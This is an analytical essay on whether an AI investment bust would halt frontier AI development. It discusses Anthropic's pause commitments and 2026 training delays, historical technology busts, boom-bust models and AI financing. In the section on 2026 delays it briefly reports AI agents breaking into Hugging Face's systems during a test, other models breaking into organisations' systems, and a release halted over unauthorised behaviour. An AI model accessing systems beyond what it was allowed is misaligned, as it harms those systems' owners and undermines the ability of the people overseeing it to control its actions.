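Anthropic's Dario Amodei applies the first premise to countries as well as companies. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, Semafor reported. He calls the fourth premise a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. According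 to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

The argument depends partly on how other developers respond. Suppose powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if an ordinary developer finishes first and a 5% chance if a careful one does. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, the risk falls to about 16%. But if its arrival made the others hurry, and their risk rose to 25%, the overall risk would be back at 20%. Any further increase in their risk would make joining more dangerous than staying out. If they copied its precautions instead, and their risk fell to 15%, the overall risk would be 12.5%.

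The main objection is that each developer who reasons this way adds to the race. Each can believe that it is the careful one, but most of them must be wrong. Anthropic's founders worried about how OpenAI was building AI, and by leaving they gave it a formidable competitor. Thezvi says Amodei admits that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He thinks this is a bad deal because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He adds that a company could set an example while staying behind the leader, without advancing the frontier.

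Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, since the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. The contest model described earlier also partly supports his case, because in it a fifth firm raises total spending by only about 7%. But the model measures only spending, and a developer that keeps taking first place can make its rivals hurry much more than one would expect from its budget.

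The third and fourth premises are hard to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. The first premise is easier to defend, because OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would clearly have continued. At most, this shows that one company can't stop the technology by leaving, but its departure might still have delayed it.

This motive doesn't depend on profit, so a fall in AI revenue wouldn't remove it. A bust could weaken it by bankrupting competitors, which would make the argument that others will build the technology anyway less convincing. But the failure of American rivals wouldn't remove Amodei's motive as long as he expected China to continue.

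### Cures, discovery and money

Developers also hope for enormous benefits. Anthropic told investors that AI could bring leaps in curing diseases and raise productivity in every part of the economy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths.

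That is a serious loss, but it isn't enough to rule out a delay. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. Someone who believes that needs a reason besides the lost cures to reject a year's delay, such as the fear that a rival would use the time to get ahead. The benefits are a stronger argument against an indefinite pause, which might mean losing them altogether. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everybody joined it.

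Some researchers want to find out whether they can build superintelligent AI. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says he expects political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why he is doing the research, Hinton answers that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet. Researchers would still be curious after an investment crash, but they would be less able to act on it, because an individual can't afford the compute to train a frontier model.

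Ambition is harder to document, since few people admit to it. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", which at least suggests they don't see building AI as an ordinary software business.

Many employees also stand to become rich. Someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares would lose $1 million if a long pause cut the share price by 10%. Employees have pledged shares to charity, so even a generous employee can want the price to rise. Employees receive special votes roughly in proportion to their pledges, thezvi explains. Coxon gave up some of this wealth by leaving before all his shares had vested, according to NDTV. Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", Quartz notes.

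These motives are usually all reasons to build the technology, so it is hard to tell which matters most. A researcher who expects the work to cure cancer, beat a reckless competitor and make a fortune does not have to choose among those goals. The motives conflict when safety calls for a delay, so developers' promises and pauses in recent years are the best evidence of how strong each motive is.

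### From a promise to pause to a call for everyone to slow down

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to match more capable models with stronger safeguards. The company would withhold any model it judged too risky until the safeguards were good enough. Other developers adopted similar policies, all of them voluntary.

Anthropic began to loosen its safety commitments. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the new one did define the fourth level's capability thresholds.

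Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows from the belief that others will build AI anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* similarly warned in 2023 that a pause hurts the companies that care most about safety unless somebody can enforce it on the rest. But the new condition makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

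In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
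3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic insisted that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He said that slowing down did not mean halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back.

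Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Thezvi writes that both companies have since given evaluators some access, but not full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic was similarly cautious in its prospectus. It disclosed a short delay to one model, but warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. An earlier draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Wang and Soni. Thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.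 The one-off delay is compatible with that interpretation.

### What developers delayed in 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February but still held back a model called Mythos from then until June. Amodei later said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In June the company suspended access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks while it reworked their safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. The suspension may have directly reduced sales, since some customers presumably went elsewhere.

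OpenAI's pauses came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test in July. In August it paused some training of its latest models for just over two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards, The Indian Express reports. The company launched GPT-6 in September and its sales surged, so the pause seems to have cost it little. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training that summer, not to match OpenAI but after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

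In late September OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, before the end of November. The lack of an October release may have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue that autumn.

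Anthropic's latest delay pushed back the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei confirmed the change on November 30 and said no specific incident had prompted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve alignment, or making AI behave as people intend. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

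*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers can still use Anthropic's existing models and that more than 100 technical employees are moving to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (UA.News) reports that the company has also postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, while research continues on a smaller scale.

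| Delay in 2026 | Length | Apparent cost | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Mythos | About four months | Much of a several-month lead | Apparently not |
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | Possibly some sales | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Just over two weeks | Little | Anthropic paused some work for its own reasons |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite, but GPT-6.2 followed within about two months | Possibly some growth in sales | Apparently not |
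| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Some of its lead, but no fall in its share price | Apparently not |

Tech Trenches is sceptical about the latest delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, giving only the risk of theft as the reason. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. But Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a business risk, and then to the public as leadership on safety after its shares had begun trading.

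Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI issued a statement about the danger on the same day as Amodei's essay. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment, but it gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

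### Why a year is harder than six weeks

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei confirmed the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But they clearly didn't regard it as a disaster.

A short delay can even save money. Of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, only 27% went to serving paying customers and the rest went to training, research and free users, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia*. A company short of chips can postpone training and use some of its training chips to serve customers. This works as long as customers still want its existing models.

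Delay does a developer more harm once competitors have something better. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic slowed down alone, the "extra year or two" that he wanted in September would use up both that lead and the one over China. Meanwhile, the company would have to keep paying for compute. Since late 2025 it has committed to at least $417 billion of chip and server rental, about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

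Anthropic's delays also came while its revenue was growing fast. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target. OpenAI came closer to such a test when it halted GPT-6.1 after missing internal targets earlier that year, but it still had plenty of cash. Even a six-week delay would be much harder for a developer that needed a new model to persuade lenders to keep it in business.

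Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei hasn't explained how the company would determine this. In 2023 Amodei and Altman didn't sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Amodei now says that the models at the time were too weak to justify one.

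Amodei's latest proposal shows that he is willing to wait longer if other developers must wait too. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

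## What earlier technology busts stopped and what they left behind

Investment busts have usually left useful technologies in place. British trains carried far more passengers in the decades after the railway crash of the 1840s, and internet traffic kept growing after 2000. But some ambitious projects have stopped for decades. Crewed flights to the Moon did, even though the engineers knew how to continue and had spare rockets. The premise that a bust removes money but leaves the knowledge, equipment and motive has therefore held only in some cases.

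### How a boom turns into a bust

A boom usually begins with a technology whose profits could be enormous but are very hard to estimate. If a new railway might earn almost nothing or a fortune, nobody can show that an optimist is paying too much for its shares. Optimists buy shares and push up the price, and their gains attract other buyers, many of whom buy with borrowed money.

The economist Hyman Minsky thought that prosperity makes borrowing more dangerous. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992), he sorts borrowers by how much of their debt they can pay out of income. Hedge borrowers can make every payment on time. Speculative borrowers can pay only the interest, so they need new loans to replace the old ones, as ERA's *Minsky on financial capitalism* explains. Ponzi borrowers can't pay the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell assets. Over a long run of good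 years, borrowers shift from hedge to speculative and Ponzi borrowing, and the economy becomes fragile without any outside shock.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% interest and has to repay $2 billion of it each year, so it owes $2.8 billion in the first year. If its income is $3 billion, it can pay the full amount and is a hedge borrower. If its income is $1 billion, it is a speculative borrower, because it can pay the $800 million of interest but not the principal due. If its interest rate then rises to 12%, the interest comes to $1.2 billion, which is more than its income, and it becomes a Ponzi borrower even though its technology and customers haven't changed.

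Companies build too much because each one plans for the share of the market it hopes to win, and those shares add up to more than 100%. If five companies each build enough to serve 40% of the customers, the industry ends up with twice the capacity it needs. Construction takes years, so they may not discover the surplus until they have spent most of the money.

Then something disappoints investors, such as a missed sales forecast or a rise in interest rates. Lenders tend to withdraw together because a speculative borrower can repay one lender only if another steps in. Borrowers who can't renew their loans sell whatever they own. Those sales lower the value of similar assets that secure other people's loans, so more lenders withdraw. Neoclouds are especially vulnerable because they borrow heavily to buy chips.

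### How common bubbles are

Most major innovations seem to have had a stock market bubble. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, testing for bubbles in the share prices of the companies that brought them to market. They found bubbles for 37 of the innovations (73%).

The study defines a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall. This is looser than defining it as a rise beyond what later earnings justify, because prices can also rise and fall when investors react sensibly to good news and then to bad. The bubbles were larger when an innovation was more radical, when it got more public attention, and when it could create business for makers of related products. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) gives the example of smartphones,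 which created business for app developers. AI has all three characteristics.

The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and raised more money when the bubble was larger. On average, their shares also beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end. For example, if a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls to $130 in an otherwise flat market, an investor who held it throughout gains 30%, while one who bought at the top loses 57%.

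The researchers started from innovations that had already proved important, so these results don't show that a technology with a bubble will probably succeed. An earlier version of the work, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), covered 16 innovations that private companies had commercialised in the United States and Britain. Choosing innovations this way leaves out government projects such as the Moon landings and anything that never reached the market.

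Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change, treats the crash as a normal stage of a technological revolution. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez’s deployment framework?* (2026) describes her view that a revolution takes 50 to 60 years. In her account, speculators pay for new infrastructure and inflate a bubble during the installation period. A crash then pushes governments to regulate and investors to look for practical uses. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the economy and brings broad growth.

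When Perez published this theory in 2002, many investors had given up on the internet, but she argued that it was partway through a transition to a golden age, according to Stratechery. She was right about the internet, but her theory's prediction for AI is less clear. She identifies five revolutions, from the industrial revolution of the late 18th century to information technology since the 1970s, and considers AI an extension of the fifth, according to The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). But information technology already had a crash in 2000, so a second one wouldn't fit the pattern neatly. The theory also rests on only five cases, all of which transformed the economy. It leaves out nuclear power, which many people in the 1950s expected to do the same.

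### A mathematical model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, build a model in which booms and busts arise without any bad news. For a single technology, they track supply (x), demand (y) and investment (z):

change in supply = b × z − d × x

change in demand = r × y × (1 − y / u) − α × x × y

change in investment = α × x × y − c × z

α × x × y represents sales. Sales reduce demand, since customers who have just bought something want less of it for a while. Sales also attract investment, which adds to supply, but only gradually, so supply can keep growing after customers have bought what they wanted. Demand recovers over time, up to a maximum of u. The other letters are fixed rates. With the numbers Roman and Bertolotti chose, the market settles if α is below about 0.005. Above that, investors respond so strongly to sales that the market cycles through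 booms and busts indefinitely.

They then connect many technologies, so that the growth of one raises the maximum demand for its neighbours. The outcome depends on the speed of this effect, σ. With α at 0.001, only a fifth of the earlier threshold, the connected markets settle down if σ is 0.001 but go through irregular booms and busts if it is 0.005. These booms and busts generally grow larger until demand collapses to zero.

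The model shows that eager investors and closely linked technologies are enough to produce a bust, even if the technology works. Roman and Bertolotti don't claim that an AI winter is inevitable. Their model can't be used to estimate how likely one is or how long it would last, because they chose the numbers to illustrate the behaviour and did not fit them to AI. Their main comparison with real booms and busts is that the model's curves look like those for trade in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021.

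The final collapse is also poor evidence that people wouldn't resume the work, because the equations leave out governments that invest for military reasons and researchers who remember how to build the technology. Roman and Bertolotti's policy advice is puzzling. They recommend helping innovations spread between fields, although faster spreading is one of the two things that cause busts in the full model. They do add that open standards could make the system more stable by reducing its dependence on a few central technologies.

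### Railways and fibre

Between 1844 and 1847 the British Parliament authorised about 9,000 miles of new railway. Investors could usually buy shares for a deposit of around a tenth of the price, and the companies demanded the rest as they built. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then fell by about two-thirds by 1850. The companies' demands for payment made the fall worse, because many shareholders had to sell other shares to raise the money.

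Spending on railway construction in Britain peaked in 1847, two years after railway share prices did, at roughly £44 million, or about 7% of national income. It fell by about three-quarters over the next few years, and companies never built about a third of the authorised lines. The bust ruined many shareholders, but the network never stopped growing. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway in 1850, three times as many as in 1843, and about 9,000 by 1860. The number of passengers more than doubled during the 1850s.

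In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was actually doubling about once a year. The companies cut capital spending by more than half between 2000 and 2003, and some of the largest, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt. By most estimates, less than a tenth of the fibre was carrying any traffic in 2002. New owners bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost, and cheap bandwidth later helped services such as YouTube to grow.

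The number of people online grew every year during and after the dot-com bust, but investment took more than a decade to recover. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between 2000 and 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. American venture capital investment fell by about 80%, from roughly $105 billion in 2000 to $20 billion in 2003, and did not pass its 2000 record until 2018. Many online shops closed, but Amazon survived a fall of more than 90% in its share price.

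### The AI winters

AI's own history is less reassuring, because a few sponsors paid for most of the early research. In the 1960s, the American military's research agency, now called DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives three reasons for this dependence: a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had no products to attract other funders.

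In 1973 a British research council that wanted to justify withdrawing money from a laboratory in Edinburgh commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His report was scathing, and large-scale British funding did not return for a decade. In the United States, Congress limited the military to funding research with a direct military use. DARPA moved money away from robotics and ended a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year.

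Haigh argues that this period, often called the first AI winter, was not one. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest more than money, since anyone can join without a research grant. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that DARPA's funding for the three leading university laboratories did not "diminish much". AI research therefore went through a real winter in Britain in the 1970s, but in the United States it mostly faced stricter conditions.

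Rivalry with Japan revived government funding for AI. In the early 1980s the Japanese government committed $850 million to building intelligent computers, and American researchers warned that their country would fall behind. DARPA responded in 1983 with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. According to the National Research Council, federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Britain also started a £350 million programme.

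Companies also invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules collected from human experts. The computer maker DEC claimed that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But customers found that these programs, which were meant to replace experts, needed new experts to maintain them. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, and few other companies could afford that. Around the same time, cheaper general-purpose computers wiped out the market for specialised AI machines, an industry worth about half a billion dollars.

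DARPA gave up its main AI project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987 and moved on to other kinds of computing. Start-ups could no longer find investors, and universities found grants harder to get. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, about 25 years after the peak.

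A lot of AI work continued under other names or with other funders. IBM developed speech recognition and translation based on statistics. Bell Labs read handwritten digits with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting connections between simulated neurons. By 1996, banks were using the technology to process cheques. Geoffrey Hinton continued his neural network research in Canada. The National Research Council counted more than 900 American AI-related patents in 1996, up from about 100 in 1985, although looser patent rules contributed to the increase.

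Investors returned after 2012, when Hinton and two students easily won an image-recognition competition with a neural network called AlexNet. They trained it on graphics chips, which were cheap because video game players had paid for their development. Neither the method nor the hardware came from the AI boom of the 1980s, which had mostly funded expert systems.

This supports the premise that knowledge survives a bust. A professor with a few students could keep neural network research going for very little money. Haigh adds that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones, so a bust might improve research if the popular approach is a dead end. But AI needed a new method and decades of falling computing costs to recover. A university could keep studying today's ideas on a similar budget, but it couldn't train a frontier model.

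### Three technologies that stalled

American electricity companies ordered a record 41 nuclear reactors in 1973. Demand for electricity then grew more slowly than they expected, interest rates rose, and reactors became much more expensive to build, partly because regulators required more safety features. The companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they ordered no more for decades. The industry was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 turned many Europeans against nuclear power, and Italy closed all its reactors.

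About 35 years passed before an American company began building another reactor that it went on to finish. By then, many experienced workers and specialised suppliers had gone, and much of the practical skill had gone with them, although the drawings and the physics survived. The first two new reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the estimated cost. A long bust could cause a similar loss of skill in AI, where a few experienced teams have much of the knowledge about training large models.

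France built most of its reactors after American orders had collapsed, and China and South Korea were still building them in the 2020s. Existing American reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. So a country that stops building a technology may keep using it while another takes the lead.

Supersonic airliners failed more completely. Britain and France first flew Concorde in 1969, and airlines took options to buy dozens. But it burned a lot of fuel for an aircraft with about 100 seats, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973. Only the British and French national airlines bought it, and just 14 entered service. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and the Soviet one carried passengers for less than a year.

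Concorde made its last flight in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic travel since. An American start-up flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, but it still had to develop an airliner. Air travel as a whole boomed. The Boeing 747, which first flew in 1969, the same year as Concorde, could carry about four times as many people, and most passengers preferred cheaper tickets to faster flights.

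Crewed lunar flight ended soon after it succeeded. NASA's share of American government spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966, three years before the first landing, and fell to about 1% by 1975. NASA cancelled its last three planned landings in 1970, and the rockets it had already built for some of them became museum exhibits. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972. The knowledge and some of the equipment remained after the funding fell, but the main motive was gone because the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon.

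As in aviation, a more modest version of space technology flourished. Satellites for communication, navigation and weather forecasting had paying users and became a large industry. AI could develop in the same way, with companies selling ever cheaper assistants while nobody pays for an attempt at superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a more capable AI, unlike a faster airliner, can help build its successor.

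### Why lists of recoveries mislead

People who expect AI to survive a crash usually mention railways, electricity and the internet, which are easy to remember because everybody still uses them. Few people mention the atmospheric railway, which used air pressure to move trains. Investors backed it during the same boom as ordinary railways, but the best-known line, in Devon, stopped using it after about a year.

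Suppose that 100 technologies have a boom and a bust, and 40 recover. If writers remember 36 of the recoveries but only 6 of the 60 failures, 86% of the 42 cases on their list will be recoveries, even though the true rate is 40%. Nobody has a complete list of actual technology busts, so their recovery rate is unknown.

The result also depends on what counts as the same technology. Expert systems never regained their former importance, and AI recovered only in the sense that people pursued the same goal with a different method. That is encouraging for someone who expects superintelligence eventually, but little comfort to investors in the method that failed.

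It is also impossible to prove that a technology will never come back. A supersonic airliner might enter service in the 2030s, and people may soon return to the Moon. Someone who says that busts only delay technologies can therefore describe any failure as a long delay. The claim can be tested only with a time limit. With a limit of 20 years, nuclear construction in the United States, supersonic airliners and crewed lunar landings count against it, as does the AI winter of the 1980s if it is measured by conference attendance.

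### What separates recoveries from failures

Four conditions might explain why some technologies recovered quickly: falling prices brought in more customers, the equipment outlasted the bust, many independent funders supported the technology, and the public accepted it.

| Case | Did falling prices bring many more customers? | Did the equipment outlast the bust? | Who paid? | Did the public accept it? |
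|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Yes | Yes | Thousands of private investors | Mostly |
| Fibre and the internet | Yes | Yes | Many companies and investors | Yes |
| Expert systems | No, upkeep stayed expensive | Mostly not | A few governments and many companies | Few people objected |
| Western nuclear power | No, costs rose | Yes | Electricity companies and governments | Often not |
| Supersonic airliners | No, tickets stayed expensive | Yes, for 27 years | Mostly governments | Not over land |
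| Crewed lunar flight | It had no customers | Partly | One government in each country that tried | Support faded |

The two groups differ most clearly in whether prices fell. Demand for railways and the internet grew as prices fell, so new owners could profit from assets they had bought cheaply. Durable equipment helped them but wasn't enough on its own, since reactors and Concordes lasted for decades without leading to new orders. Public opposition did the most damage where companies needed official permission to build or fly. Six cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions often occur together.

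Ordinary AI products meet the first condition, because usage has grown faster than prices have fallen. That demand does not guarantee that anyone would pay for superintelligence after a crash, just as demand for air travel did not guarantee demand for Concorde.

AI also has more funders than it did in the 1980s, including customers, advertisers, shareholders, lenders and several governments. But they protect the research only if they don't all leave at the same time. Shareholders and lenders read the same news, so they would probably withdraw together. Income from search advertising or a defence ministry depends on other things, so it is more reliable in a crash.

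Public acceptance is the condition where AI looks weakest. Opposition to data centres already resembles opposition to nuclear power, with local authorities able to block new sites but rarely closing existing ones. A serious accident could turn that opposition into national bans. The nuclear example suggests the effect would be greatest if investors were already leaving, and that other countries might carry on.

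### How long rails, fibre and chips last

The iron rails of the 1840s wore out within a decade or so on busy lines, but much of the money had gone into land, cuttings, tunnels and bridges. Trains still use many of those routes. Optical fibre is usually designed to last 20 to 25 years and can last longer. Engineers can also send far more data through old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. Cable that nobody needed in 2002 was therefore still valuable five or ten years later.

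AI chips lose their value much sooner. Large technology companies generally assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. In 2025 Amazon cut its assumption for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry has argued that two or three years is more realistic, because Nvidia releases a better generation about once a year. The assumption has a large effect on reported profits. Chips that cost $60 billion add $10 billion a year to reported costs if a company assumes they last six years, but $20 billion if it assumes three.

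An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a chip cost $30,000 to buy and costs $2,000 a year to power and house. If rental prices collapse and it earns only $4,000 a year, the owner will never recover the purchase price but should still keep it running. If the owner goes bankrupt, someone who buys the chip for $5,000 can make a good profit. A crash can therefore ruin chip owners while most of their chips keep running. It may even keep old chips in use longer if companies buy fewer new ones.

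Because of the boom, most chips in use were also bought recently. Suppose that purchases doubled every year before the bust, that every chip lasts exactly six years, and that purchases then stop. After three years, 89% of the chips would still be working. After five years about half would be left, and after six years none. If chips lasted only three years, 57% would remain after two years and none after three. Developers could therefore get through a short bust with the chips they already had, but in a bust as long as the last AI winter they would have to replace all of them.

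Data-centre buildings and power connections last for decades, which makes them more like the railway routes. Companies that resumed the work after a long bust would need new chips but could install many of them in existing sites.

### Whether a bubble can speed up progress

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue in their book *Boom* (2024) that some bubbles are good for progress because large projects need many people to take risks at the same time. A power company won't build for data centres that may never open, and nobody will open a data centre without power. If everyone becomes wildly optimistic at once, they all build, and each investment makes the others more useful. Hobart and Huber contrast bubbles like this, which form around a vision of a very different future, with those in which people bet that an existing trend will continue.

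The study of 51 innovations partly supports them, because it found that companies raised more money when their bubbles were larger. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) concludes that speculation does not significantly change how many patents companies produce or how good they are. The paper examined more than a million patents and found that during bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, although the innovation hurt their profits.

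That objection is serious if a bubble is supposed to produce discoveries, but weaker if the benefit is infrastructure, because a patent count misses most of the value of a railway or a cable. The patents also came from publicly traded companies, so the count leaves out private start-ups. AI falls somewhere in between, because data centres are infrastructure that researchers also use to make discoveries.

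A boom can also delay a technology overall, if the bust that follows stops work for longer than the boom saved. Suppose a technology needs 20 years of work at a steady pace. A boom gets ten years' worth done in three, saving seven years, but the bust then stops all work for eight. If work then resumes at the steady pace, the technology arrives after 21 years, a year later than it would have without the boom.

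Hobart and Huber count the Apollo programme among their good bubbles because it absorbed an extraordinary amount of money and talent to pursue one vision. It put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, probably much sooner than a cautious programme would have. But its rocket was too expensive for anyone else to want, and nobody has landed on the Moon since the programme ended more than fifty years ago.

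## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell steeply from October 2026, and some of the weaker companies could borrow only at very high interest rates. Analysts still expected the largest companies to spend more on AI in 2027 than in 2026. By early December, share prices had crashed but there was not yet an investment bust, so the claim that AI research would survive one remained largely untested.

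### Spending more than they earn

The credit-rating agency Moody's estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the AI cloud provider CoreWeave will together spend about $800 billion on capital investment in 2026. In the year to June, they generated $644 billion of cash after paying dividends, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026). The two periods don't match exactly, but the companies have to cover the gap of roughly $156 billion with savings, borrowing or new share sales.

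Moody's thinks most of these companies can carry more debt. In mid-2026 the five hyperscalers owed about $770 billion by its measure. They had promised to spend another $2.8 trillion, most of which the measure leaves out. About $1 trillion of that was rent for data centres whose leases hadn't started. A company normally records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building, so it can promise 15 years of rent on a half-built data centre without reporting more debt.

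Leasing also shifts the borrowing to the building's owner, who takes out a loan to construct it, often from a bank or a private credit fund (an investment fund that lends directly to companies), and repays it from the rent. Moody's expects more of the risk to end up with such lenders. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total financial exposure at more than $4 trillion and describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

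Financing is circular when suppliers pay for their own customers' purchases. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the developer, but no money has come in from outside. The investment turns out to be sensible if the developer later earns enough from its own customers. Otherwise, the chip maker loses its investment and a large customer at the same time.

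Nvidia has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, according to Investing News Network (2026). The promise makes CoreWeave a safer borrower. But Nvidia would have to pay when few people wanted to rent its chips, which is also when its own sales would probably be falling.

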